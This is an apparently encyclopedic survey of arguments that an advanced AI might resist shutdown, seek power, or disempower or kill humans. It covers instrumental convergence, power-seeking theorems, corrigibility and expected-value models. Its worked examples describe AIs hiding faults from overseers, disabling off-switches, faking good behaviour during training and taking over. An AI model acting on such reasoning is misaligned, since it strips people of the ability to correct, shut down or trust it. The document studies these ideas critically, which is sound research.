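# Game-theoretic reasons an advanced AI might restrict or eliminate humans

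## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Some researchers expect that a sufficiently capable AI could have reasons to restrict or kill humans even if nobody built it to be hostile and it felt nothing towards people. Humans can switch it off and build other AIs that compete with it, and they use land, energy and matter that it could use itself. These facts may make it harder for an AI to achieve almost any aim. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed the idea since the early 2000s, and some now state it in terms of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

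The standard example is a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If its owners switch it off, it makes no more paperclips. If they become unhappy with it and build a second AI that makes staples, the two will compete for steel. The AI could also make more paperclips by using the steel in bridges and the electricity that heats houses. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because paperclips have none of the emotional associations of curing cancer or winning wars. The goal looks harmless even if pursuing it causes harm. The AI doesn't need to be conscious either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what humans want of it, could threaten people only if it were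 conscious.

An AI may have a reason to remove an obstacle and still not gain by trying. The paperclip AI, for example, may have every reason to disable its off-switch but still end up worse off for trying if the attempt is likely to fail. Even an attempt that would succeed may require nothing more harmful than cutting a wire.

### From chess robots to paperclips

The argument depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent is a system that has goals and chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve those goals. Its final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it wants because they help achieve the final goal. The paperclip AI's final goal is to make paperclips, and its instrumental goals include getting steel and electricity and staying switched on. "Wants" is shorthand. When Salib and Goldstein (2026) refer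 to an AI's goals in their law review article on AI rights, they mean only that its actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others.

Steve Omohundro posted the pioneering paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, in November 2007 and published it in a conference volume the following February. The paper argues that AI systems with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His claim is therefore about defaults, which a designer might be able to remove.

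Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* gives a ten-minute version of the argument, using a chess robot as the example. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it will rate being turned off very low and act to prevent it. It will also try to break into other machines and copy itself.

The paperclip example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a well-meaning team that makes a mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he separated the two claims the story depends on.

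The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a very intelligent machine could care only about the decimals of pi. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty would make those truths motivate it. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so predicting which goals training will in fact produce requires a different kind of evidence. Salib and Goldstein recount a small experiment in which an AI learned to collect apples in a simulated world full of monsters, picking up shields for protection. When the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Nobody had intended shields to be more than a means of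 protection, but collecting them had become a goal in its own right.

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The paper lists staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. Bostrom thought that for software that can copy itself, keeping the goal may matter more than the survival of any particular copy. The paperclip AI loses as much if its owners retrain it to make staples as if they delete it. In this argument, shutdown therefore means anything after which the AI no longer pursues its goal, including deletion, replacement and retraining.

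An AI with a modest goal might still want a lot of resources. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that has to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use spare resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI continues as long as checking has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do. The argument depends heavily on the first condition, since an AI that saw even a small downside to using resources would stop at some point.

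Bostrom concluded that an agent of this sort would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats. If such an agent cooperates with people because that yields the most decimals of pi, it will stop once it expects more decimals from destroying them. Bostrom also conceded that other powerful agents complicate the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understood. Neither Omohundro's list of drives nor Bostrom's list of convergent goals has a separate entry for rival AIs, but the worry about them follows from the entries they do have, because a rival is both a threat and a competitor for resources.

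The best-known one-line version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose lecture slides have a robot reason, "I can't fetch the coffee if I'm dead". Russell's 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, argues that a robot whose sole task is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off-switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. Russell went further in an online debate, in a passage reproduced in *Fetch The Coffee!*. If such a robot had a button that switched off the human, it would press the button however small the chance that the human would otherwise switch the robot off, and it would need neither hatred nor a survival instinct to do so. This is mathematically correct if pressing the button doesn't hinder the robot's task at all, but if pressing takes time or might go wrong, some chances of shutdown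 are too small to make it worthwhile.

The most widely known recent statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. In the book's online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end and wipe out humanity in the process. They add that the title is a warning, like one shouted at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, and does not express complete certainty.

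That conclusion requires more premises than instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical paper, lists three: that powerful agents of this kind will be feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that well-aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals, but says he is uncertain how much weight the whole argument deserves. Others dispute even the limited version and the theorems that bear on it.

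### Expected utility and a game between two bakeries

The argument needs a rule of choice to get from the claim that an AI has a reason to restrict or eliminate humans to the claim that it would. The usual rule is that an agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, the paperclip AI might count one unit of utility per paperclip and have to choose between an old machine that will certainly make 1,000 and a new one that has an even chance of making 3,000 or none. The new machine has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 1,500, compared with 1,000 for the old one, so the AI uses the new machine, although many people would choose the certain 1,000.

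Omohundro argued that advanced AIs would come to maximize expected utility. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel, and others can exploit such inconsistencies for profit. A system able to examine and rewrite itself would therefore have reason to remove them. Bostrom found this less convincing, because an agent that does not expect to meet such exploiters loses little by being somewhat inconsistent. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments like Omohundro's and adopts expected utility only as an assumption. That seems right, since the assumption makes the calculations possible but a real AI may depart from it.

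A decision is different when the outcome also depends on someone else's choice. For example, suppose a large bakery and a small one on the same street are each deciding whether to open on Sundays. The numbers are their payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for each player by that player's own goals. Here the payoffs are profits in hundreds of dollars, with the large bakery's listed first.

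| | Small bakery opens | Small bakery stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Large bakery opens** | 3, −1 | 5, 0 |
| **Large bakery stays closed** | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |

The large bakery earns more by opening, whatever the small one does (3 against 0, or 5 against 0), so opening is its dominant strategy. The small bakery has no dominant strategy, because it should open if the large one stays closed and stay closed if the large one opens. But its owner can read the table too and will expect the large bakery to open, so the large one opens and the small one stays closed. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, since neither bakery would gain by changing only its own choice.

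An equilibrium isn't always best for the players as a group. The two bakeries would earn a total of 6 instead of 5 if only the small one opened. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AIs may face something worse, a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the best choice for each side whatever the other does, but leaves both worse off than they would be at peace.

Like the small bakery's owner, the AI in this argument must be able to predict someone else's decision. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI that could not anticipate people's reasons for switching it off would take no precautions, and people might easily switch it off.

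### What "restrict or eliminate" can mean

Salib and Goldstein write of an incentive to "permanently disempower or destroy humans", and that "or" covers a lot of ground. For the paperclip AI the options include at least these:

- Disabling its off-switch, or copying itself to computers its owners do not control. People lose their power over one machine and otherwise live as before.
- Barring people from AI research, for instance by controlling the supply of advanced chips. This deals with future rivals, and a person who never meant to build an AI might hardly notice.
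- Seizing infrastructure such as power stations, steelworks or communication networks. That yields resources directly, and it also gives the AI something to bargain with.
- Permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose for good the ability to decide their own future, whether or not they survive. A takeover, where an AI or a group of AIs gains control that humans cannot reverse, would bring this about.
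- Killing people, whether those who stand in the way or everyone.

The reasons behind the argument support different outcomes. If the AI's concern is interference, killing is one remedy among several. Bostrom noted in a 2003 paper that an unrivalled superintelligence could kill all other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour, or block their attempts to interfere. If the AI wants resources, disempowering people doesn't remove the conflict, because they still need farmland and energy that it could use for something else. People could then die without the AI ever aiming at their deaths, because it had taken the land and energy they live on. A case for killing therefore needs more than a case for restriction does. Either people must remain dangerous for as long as they live, or the AI must gain more from what they use than it loses by removing them or letting them die.

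### Why the AI's strength matters

Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by how a contest with humanity would go. Humans can reliably control a low-power AI, however much its interests conflict with theirs. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. A moderate-power AI has some chance of winning but also a real risk of losing. They put the systems of early 2026 in the low-power group. However, their example, GPT-4, dates from 2023, and they also report that in April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The moderate group covers AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin above and below. An AI somewhat less intelligent than a person could still belong there because it can copy itself and work around the clock.

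A stronger AI is more likely to succeed at taking control, which can change its best choice even if its goal stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the paperclip AI values control of the world at 100, carrying on with its job at 60, and a failed attempt at 0, because humans would then shut it down. With a 1% chance of success, an attempt has an expected value of 1, so the AI does better to make paperclips as instructed. With a 99% chance, the expected value is 99, so it does better to try. Good behaviour from a weak AI is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one with the same goal would behave.

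When an AI is vastly more powerful than humans, models of conflict have nothing to add, because its losses from fighting shrink towards zero as the gap in power grows. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, compares this situation to people stepping on ant-hills. Such an AI also has less reason to fear being shut down. It might still act against humans to take the matter and energy they use, or to stop them from building another AI as strong as itself. Salib and Goldstein caution that even a superintelligence may not be in this position if human labour remains useful to it.

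At intermediate chances of success, the AI's best choice depends on what it expects humans to do. With a 50% chance of success, an attack is worth 50. Peace is worth 60 if people let the AI go on making paperclips, so it should keep the peace. But if it expects them to shut it down sooner or later, peace might be worth only 40, and it should attack.

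## Would most goals lead an AI to seek power over people?

The imaginary paperclip AI has reasons to stay switched on and to gather steel. Under Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, AIs with a wide range of other goals would have similar reasons, and since the mid-2010s several researchers have tried to state the thesis mathematically. Most of them consider all the goals an AI might have and count how many favour the option that gives it more power. In simple settings, most goals do. It is much less clear whether these results predict what a real AI would want, or whether the power involved is power over people.

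### Counting goals

Suppose an AI can either let people shut it down or stay on and choose one of three other outcomes, A, B and C. Its goal gives the four outcomes the values 10, 6, 3 and 0, but people don't know which value belongs to which outcome. Of the 24 ways to match them up, six give shutdown the 10, so the AI does best to shut down. In the other 18, the 10 goes to A, B or C, so the AI does best to stay on. If all 24 are equally likely, the AI avoids shutdown in 75% of cases.

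The particular values don't matter as long as they differ. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of A, B or C turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. Each shutdown goal therefore has three such counterparts, and no two shutdown goals share one. If staying on left 99 outcomes open instead of three, the AI would avoid shutdown in 99% of cases.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this swapping argument into a theorem. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and each action leads to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible, with later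 rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

The theorem compares two actions under two assumptions. The first is that the futures open to the agent after the first action include a copy of those open after the second, so that the copy matches the original once some states swap labels. The second is that the agent can't reach those futures by any other route. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

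That guarantees only a tie or better, which is weaker than the 75% in the example. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved the stronger result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If n different swaps each turn a choice from the smaller set of outcomes into a choice from the larger one, and never produce the same goal twice, then at least n times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the example, n is three.

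How often the AI avoids shutdown also depends on its patience. Suppose staying on leads first to a waiting room, and then to A, B or C. An AI with a discount factor near zero looks only one step ahead, so it compares shutdown with the waiting room and avoids shutdown half the time. An AI with a discount factor near 1 cares about where it ends up, so it again avoids shutdown 75% of the time.

Turner and colleagues also define "power" exactly, as the reward an agent could earn from a given state onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state scores 0.5, a state with a choice of two lasting outcomes scores 0.67, and a state with a choice of three scores 0.75. This measure doesn't include other people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others,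 but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking this kind of power would disempower anyone else.

More power is not always the better choice. In one example, an agent can go to a place that leads to three end states or to a place that leads to only two of them. The first place gives the agent more power, but the second is better for two-thirds of random goals because going through the first would be a detour.

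The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally, which real systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the second assumption. Their result requires only that the decision-maker, which needn't be clever, is "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings, such as the rewards it trains on, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. For example, a player in the video game Pac-Man might have a setting from 1 to 6 and run into the ghost at 1 but escape at every other value. It then survives under five of the six settings. A player that runs into the ghost at every setting is not retargetable, so their result doesn't apply to it.

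Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the point with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of traps and treasure. An older learning algorithm never left the first room, so no choice of rewards could have trained it to leave. An algorithm that explores well can learn to go almost anywhere, and since far more outcomes lie outside the first room than inside it, most rewards would train it to leave. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. If so, the flexibility that makes a training method useful would also produce the tendency to keep options open, and the absence of that tendency in weak systems would be little evidence that stronger ones will lack it.

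### Which option gives more power?

These theorems hold for particular kinds of goal and world. Tarsney makes this complaint about the whole family, including an early result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares from 2016, and wanted a version that assumed less. The 2016 model divides the world into separate regions, and the agent decides how to spread its resources among them, under fixed rules for how resources used in one step produce new ones in the next.

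He uses a decision tree, a branching diagram in which the agent chooses at some forks and chance decides at others. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every fork where it has a choice, so each strategy produces a lottery, a list of the final outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's power at a given point in the tree depends on which lotteries it can still bring about from there.

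The agent maximises expected utility, but its utilities are random. Tarsney assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely goal, that no goal is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then tests four types of power. A type is weakly convergent if such an agent, choosing between two positions, is at least as likely to pick the one with more of that power as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to pick that one, and absolutely convergent if it picks that one with probability 1.

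| What the more powerful position offers | How convergent it is |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries, and some more | Strictly |
| All the other position's lotteries, with room to shift each one a little in every direction | Absolutely |
| A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and some more | Only weakly |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift each one in every direction | Strictly |

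In the first row, the extra lotteries can't hurt the agent, and for some goals they help. Extra money or computing power roughly fits the second row, because whatever the agent wants, it can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Survival usually fits one of these two rows. An AI that is off has only one lottery, and an AI that is on could get the same one by doing nothing. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealisation. It is least accurate when people want the AI off. If the AI has just disabled its off-switch, its owners may be coming to destroy it, and doing nothing no longer leads to the future that shutdown would have brought.

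Relabelling weakens the result because the extra lotteries may be useless. In Tarsney's example, one branch gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), so it contains a relabelled copy of the first branch plus another lottery. But the third outcome always has a probability of 1/6, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers the first outcome or the second. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it takes the "more powerful" branch only half the time.

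Many pairs of positions fit none of the four rows, and Tarsney proves that no cleverer definition could rank them all. Take four possible outcomes and two positions. In the veto position the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each. In the boost position it can raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6. Now consider two agents:

- An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and one a utility of 0. The veto is worth 1 to it and the boost only 5/6, so it takes the veto.
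- An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The veto is worth 1/3 to it and the boost 1/2, so it takes the boost.

Random agents will tend to choose the veto if most are of the first sort, and the boost if most are of the second. Tarsney's three conditions don't determine which sort is more common, so no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what an agent with an unknown goal will choose. This matters for the argument about people because real choices usually involve such trade-offs. For example, an AI that cooperates with its owners may gain access to laboratories and customers that it would lose by seizing a power station.

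The difficulty shrinks when an agent has a good chance at absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected utility maximiser can't value any position more than that, and it values almost absolute power almost as much. Whether to try for it still depends on the odds, as it did for the paperclip AI. Suppose an AI rates outcomes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If not seeking power is worth 0.95 and a failed attempt would bring about the worst outcome, it needs a chance of success above 95%. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of a superintelligence that could take over than that of AIs in a crowded world like the present one, where pursuing power is risky and no one has a realistic chance of anything like absolute power.

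Even absolute power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would defer to anyone who suggested others. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. That fairly describes a misaligned AI and its owners, but their conflict comes from what their goals are and cannot be derived from the value of power alone.

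### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow's main objection to Bostrom's argument, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), is that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by first improving itself or hoarding resources.

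Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would be negligible to it. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires. That is right for an AI that might want anything, including to avoid effort or meddling. It is less persuasive for an AI that cares only about paperclips, because the only drawback it would recognise is having fewer paperclips.

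Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence has random desires, and finds three biases in what it would choose. First, it would favour choices that leave less to chance. For example, a coin toss between two outcomes is never better than taking the preferred one. Second, it would favour keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected. Third, it would favour choices that give it more choices later, though Gallow warns that this only sometimes coincides with seeking survival, resources or power. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe weakly at best. Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the second bias, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

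Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), challenges an earlier step in the argument. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, opening an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. Bostrom's argument depends on the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so it requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin examines two kinds of account from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and the other on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that both undermine the premise.

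The simplest reply to Sharadin is that an expected utility maximiser doesn't need the concept of promotion. It compares the value of seizing a steelworks with the value of leaving it alone and chooses the option with the higher value, whether or not the seizure counts as "promoting" paperclips. Sharadin's objection therefore applies more to Bostrom's wording than to Tarsney's proofs.

Gallow's argument is harder to answer. Tarsney shows that the value of power can affect behaviour. If one position offers every lottery that another does, with room to improve on each, any agent with preferences will accept at least some small risk to reach it. The amount of risk it will accept depends on its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on random desires by arguing that the human ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal. But the paper concedes that the direction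 of an incentive does not yield a prediction without its size, and Gallow was asking about the size.

### How much power would it pursue?

Philosophers most often discuss Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which David Thorstad quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith's six premises concern the years up to 2070. The first three, introduced earlier, are about why people might build powerful misaligned AIs. The other three are that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, that the problem will grow until all of humanity is disempowered, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on those before it, so their probabilities multiply. Hypothetically, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance would give all six together about a 26% chance of being true.

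Thorstad argues that the last two premises need a much stronger form of instrumental convergence than its defenders usually support. He separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

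An agent can want something useful without being willing to get it by any means. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his aims, and he pursues it in the sense that he hopes his employer will keep paying him every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI that wanted power might likewise want other things that limited how it pursued power.

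A common argument for the strongest claim is that developers will release misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals the developers did not intend, and that these AIs would take power from people to achieve those goals. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. The argument works only if the AI cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or values its own goal so highly that the gains within its reach would outweigh any harm to them.

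Training has produced unintended behaviour. One simulated agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. But both systems were very simple, and Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to take an instruction so literally. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

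That is decent evidence that the model understood what people want, but weak evidence about what it would do. A dishonest job applicant can also explain why stealing from an employer is wrong. Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI could likewise understand morality without acting on it.

Thorstad's case against the theorems is stronger. The theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown, which belongs at a later stage of Carlsmith's argument. Shutdown avoidance explains why people couldn't simply switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would start trying. Power in Turner's sense also isn't sinister, since an AI that wanted to save the whales would be better off with more options too. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

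The best reply combines two results that Thorstad treats separately. If an AI has a reason to avoid being switched off, and people can switch it off, then it has some reason to limit what people can do. Whether acting on that reason would serve its goals depends on how likely resistance is to succeed and what the AI would lose by trying. If the AI could also gain near-absolute power, Tarsney's argument implies that most random goals would make that power very attractive. A random goal gives human welfare no more weight than any other feature of the world, so few AIs with such goals would have scruples like those that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank.

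This argument supports the conclusion that an AI would take over, but only if its goals are random. It doesn't show that the AI would drive humans extinct, since an AI that controls everything might have no reason to kill anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about the strength of the desire for power. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them, and an AI might be similar.

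### Trained goals are not random draws

The most serious weakness in the counting argument is that developers don't choose an AI's goal at random. They train it towards behaviour they like, test it and train it again. Thorstad explains the problem using the swaps that the proofs rely on. Suppose an AI values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Many rearrangements of those numbers would make it resist shutdown, but the AI acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them.

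Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a mugger, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more rearrangements of his values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

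The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, a Dreamland of 97 states would contain the best outcome in 97% of cases, so most random goals would send the AI there for good. If that worked, people could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. The natural objection is that a sensible AI would see 97 ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. If so, counting states isn't enough, and the original 75% also holds only if the AI's goal distinguishes between A, B and C.

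Turner has come to doubt the practical value of the early work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post about the first theorem, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. Rewarding a system changes it, but doesn't necessarily make reward its goal.

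In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) make the most direct attempt to close the gap. They accept that training rules out most goals and ask which ones remain. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. That training fits two goals equally well, getting the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

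The proof uses the fact that training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the AI has never visited. Suppose the AI is in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or carry on. One can swap the rewards of the unvisited states in any way, and the AI would still have behaved perfectly in training. The swapping argument then works as before. The AI receives the reward for shutdown once, but it can receive the rewards of some other states repeatedly. If n states can each give their reward often enough to outweigh a single reward of the same size, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is 90%. The AI doesn't have to be extremely patient. If it can reach a state in three steps and then stay there, any discount factor above about 0.62 is enough.

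Krakovna and Kramar's argument depends mostly on two of their stated assumptions. One is that the AI cannot get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Thorstad's point about language models applies here, because a system trained on text about nearly every human concern will meet fewer surprises than an agent in a video game. But a real opportunity to take control of the world would still be a surprise. Developers can simulate such an opportunity but can't safely offer a real one, and an AI that could tell the difference might behave differently when the opportunity was real.

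Training might even reinforce misaligned goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a misaligned AI which expects its supervisors to punish bad behaviour will behave well during training. The high rewards it earns then reinforce the goals that led it to behave well, including the misaligned ones. If that happens, supervisors can't tell such an AI from an aligned one by its good results in training. The argument assumes that the AI already has misaligned goals and understands its situation, so it better explains how such goals could survive training than how likely they are to arise.

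The other important assumption is that training picks at random among the goals that fit. CoinRun is evidence against this, because in the new levels the agent kept running to the end, which was closely related to what it had learned. The agent that hoarded keys behaved similarly. Both cases show that a trained system can competently pursue the wrong goal, which is the worrying half of Krakovna and Kramar's argument. But they also suggest that the wrong goal will resemble the training task, so the fraction n/(n+1) can't serve as the probability that a given AI would resist being switched off. Estimating that probability requires knowing how the system extends what it learned to new situations, which can't be worked out by counting possible goals.

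## When would an AI gain by preventing its own shutdown?

Another approach is to start with an AI that has a definite goal and work out when resisting shutdown would serve that goal. The answer depends on how much the AI cares about the future, how likely people are to shut it down, what it would give up to resist, and how likely resistance is to work. For some ordinary values of these four factors, even an AI that cares only about its task does better by not resisting.

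### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues treated resistance to shutdown as a design problem. They wanted an agent that pursues its normal goal until its programmers press a button, then shuts down. The agent shouldn't try to stop the programmers from pressing the button, provoke them into pressing it, or press it itself, and any machines it builds should obey the button too. They used the button as a simple stand-in for correction in general, and called an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with correction.

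Rewarding an AI for shutting down can remove its reason to resist, but the reward is hard to get right. Suppose normal operation is worth 50 to an AI, and there is a 20% chance that people will press its shutdown button. The AI can hide a fault from them, which lowers its payoff by 1 but ensures that they won't press the button. If shutting down on request is worth 10, honesty gives the AI 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 and hiding the fault gives it 49, so it hides the fault. If shutting down is worth 100, the AI gains if people press the button and might do harm to make them press it. It leaves the decision to them only if the reward is close to 50. Even then, if luck raised the value of normal operation to 500, the AI would have a reason to protect itself.

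Soares and colleagues tried adding a correction that keeps the two values equal as the agent's prospects change. The resulting agent would not accept even a slight inconvenience to ensure that machines it built responded to the button, and the researchers concluded that the problem was still open. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal to meet four of the five requirements, with an extension for the requirement about new machines.

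### What resistance costs and what it gains

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when an AI without such safeguards would gain by resisting shutdown. In the model, the AI earns a reward r at each step while it is running, and it discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step. At each step, people shut it down permanently with probability p, after which it earns nothing. The AI can also "confront" people once, which reduces its reward by C and permanently ends the risk of shutdown.

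If the AI never confronts people, it earns r now. The next step's reward is worth γr, but the AI has only a 1 − p chance of still being there to receive it. Each further step multiplies the expected value by γ(1 − p) again, so the total is:

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

If it confronts people at once, it pays C and earns nothing during that step, but then it receives r at every later step:

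−C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr/(1 − γ)

For a patient AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, staying under control is worth about 50.25r, where r is its reward per step. Confrontation is worth 99r − C, where C is the AI's loss from confronting humans, so it gains by doing so if C is less than about 48.75r. For an impatient AI with a discount factor of 0.9 and the same chance of shutdown, staying under control is worth about 9.17r and confrontation is worth 9r − C, so it does better under control even if C is zero.

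The difference comes from how much each AI loses to the risk of shutdown. Without that risk, the patient AI's future would be worth 100r, so the risk lowers its value by 49.75r. The impatient AI's future would be worth 10r, and the risk lowers its value by only 0.83r, which is less than the reward it would miss during the step it spent on confrontation. The word "never" therefore depends on Saklakov's assumption that confrontation takes up a whole step. If the impatient AI could disable its off-switch without interrupting its work, it would do so whenever that meant giving up less than 0.83r.

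Saklakov also derives the discount factor above which an AI gains from confrontation that carries no penalty. The formula simplifies to 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 when p is 1%, just above the impatient AI's discount factor. The practical meaning of these numbers depends on the length of a step. If a step is a day, the patient AI values a reward 69 days away half as much as one today. For the impatient AI, the value halves in less than a week. The model doesn't show which of the two a real system would resemble.

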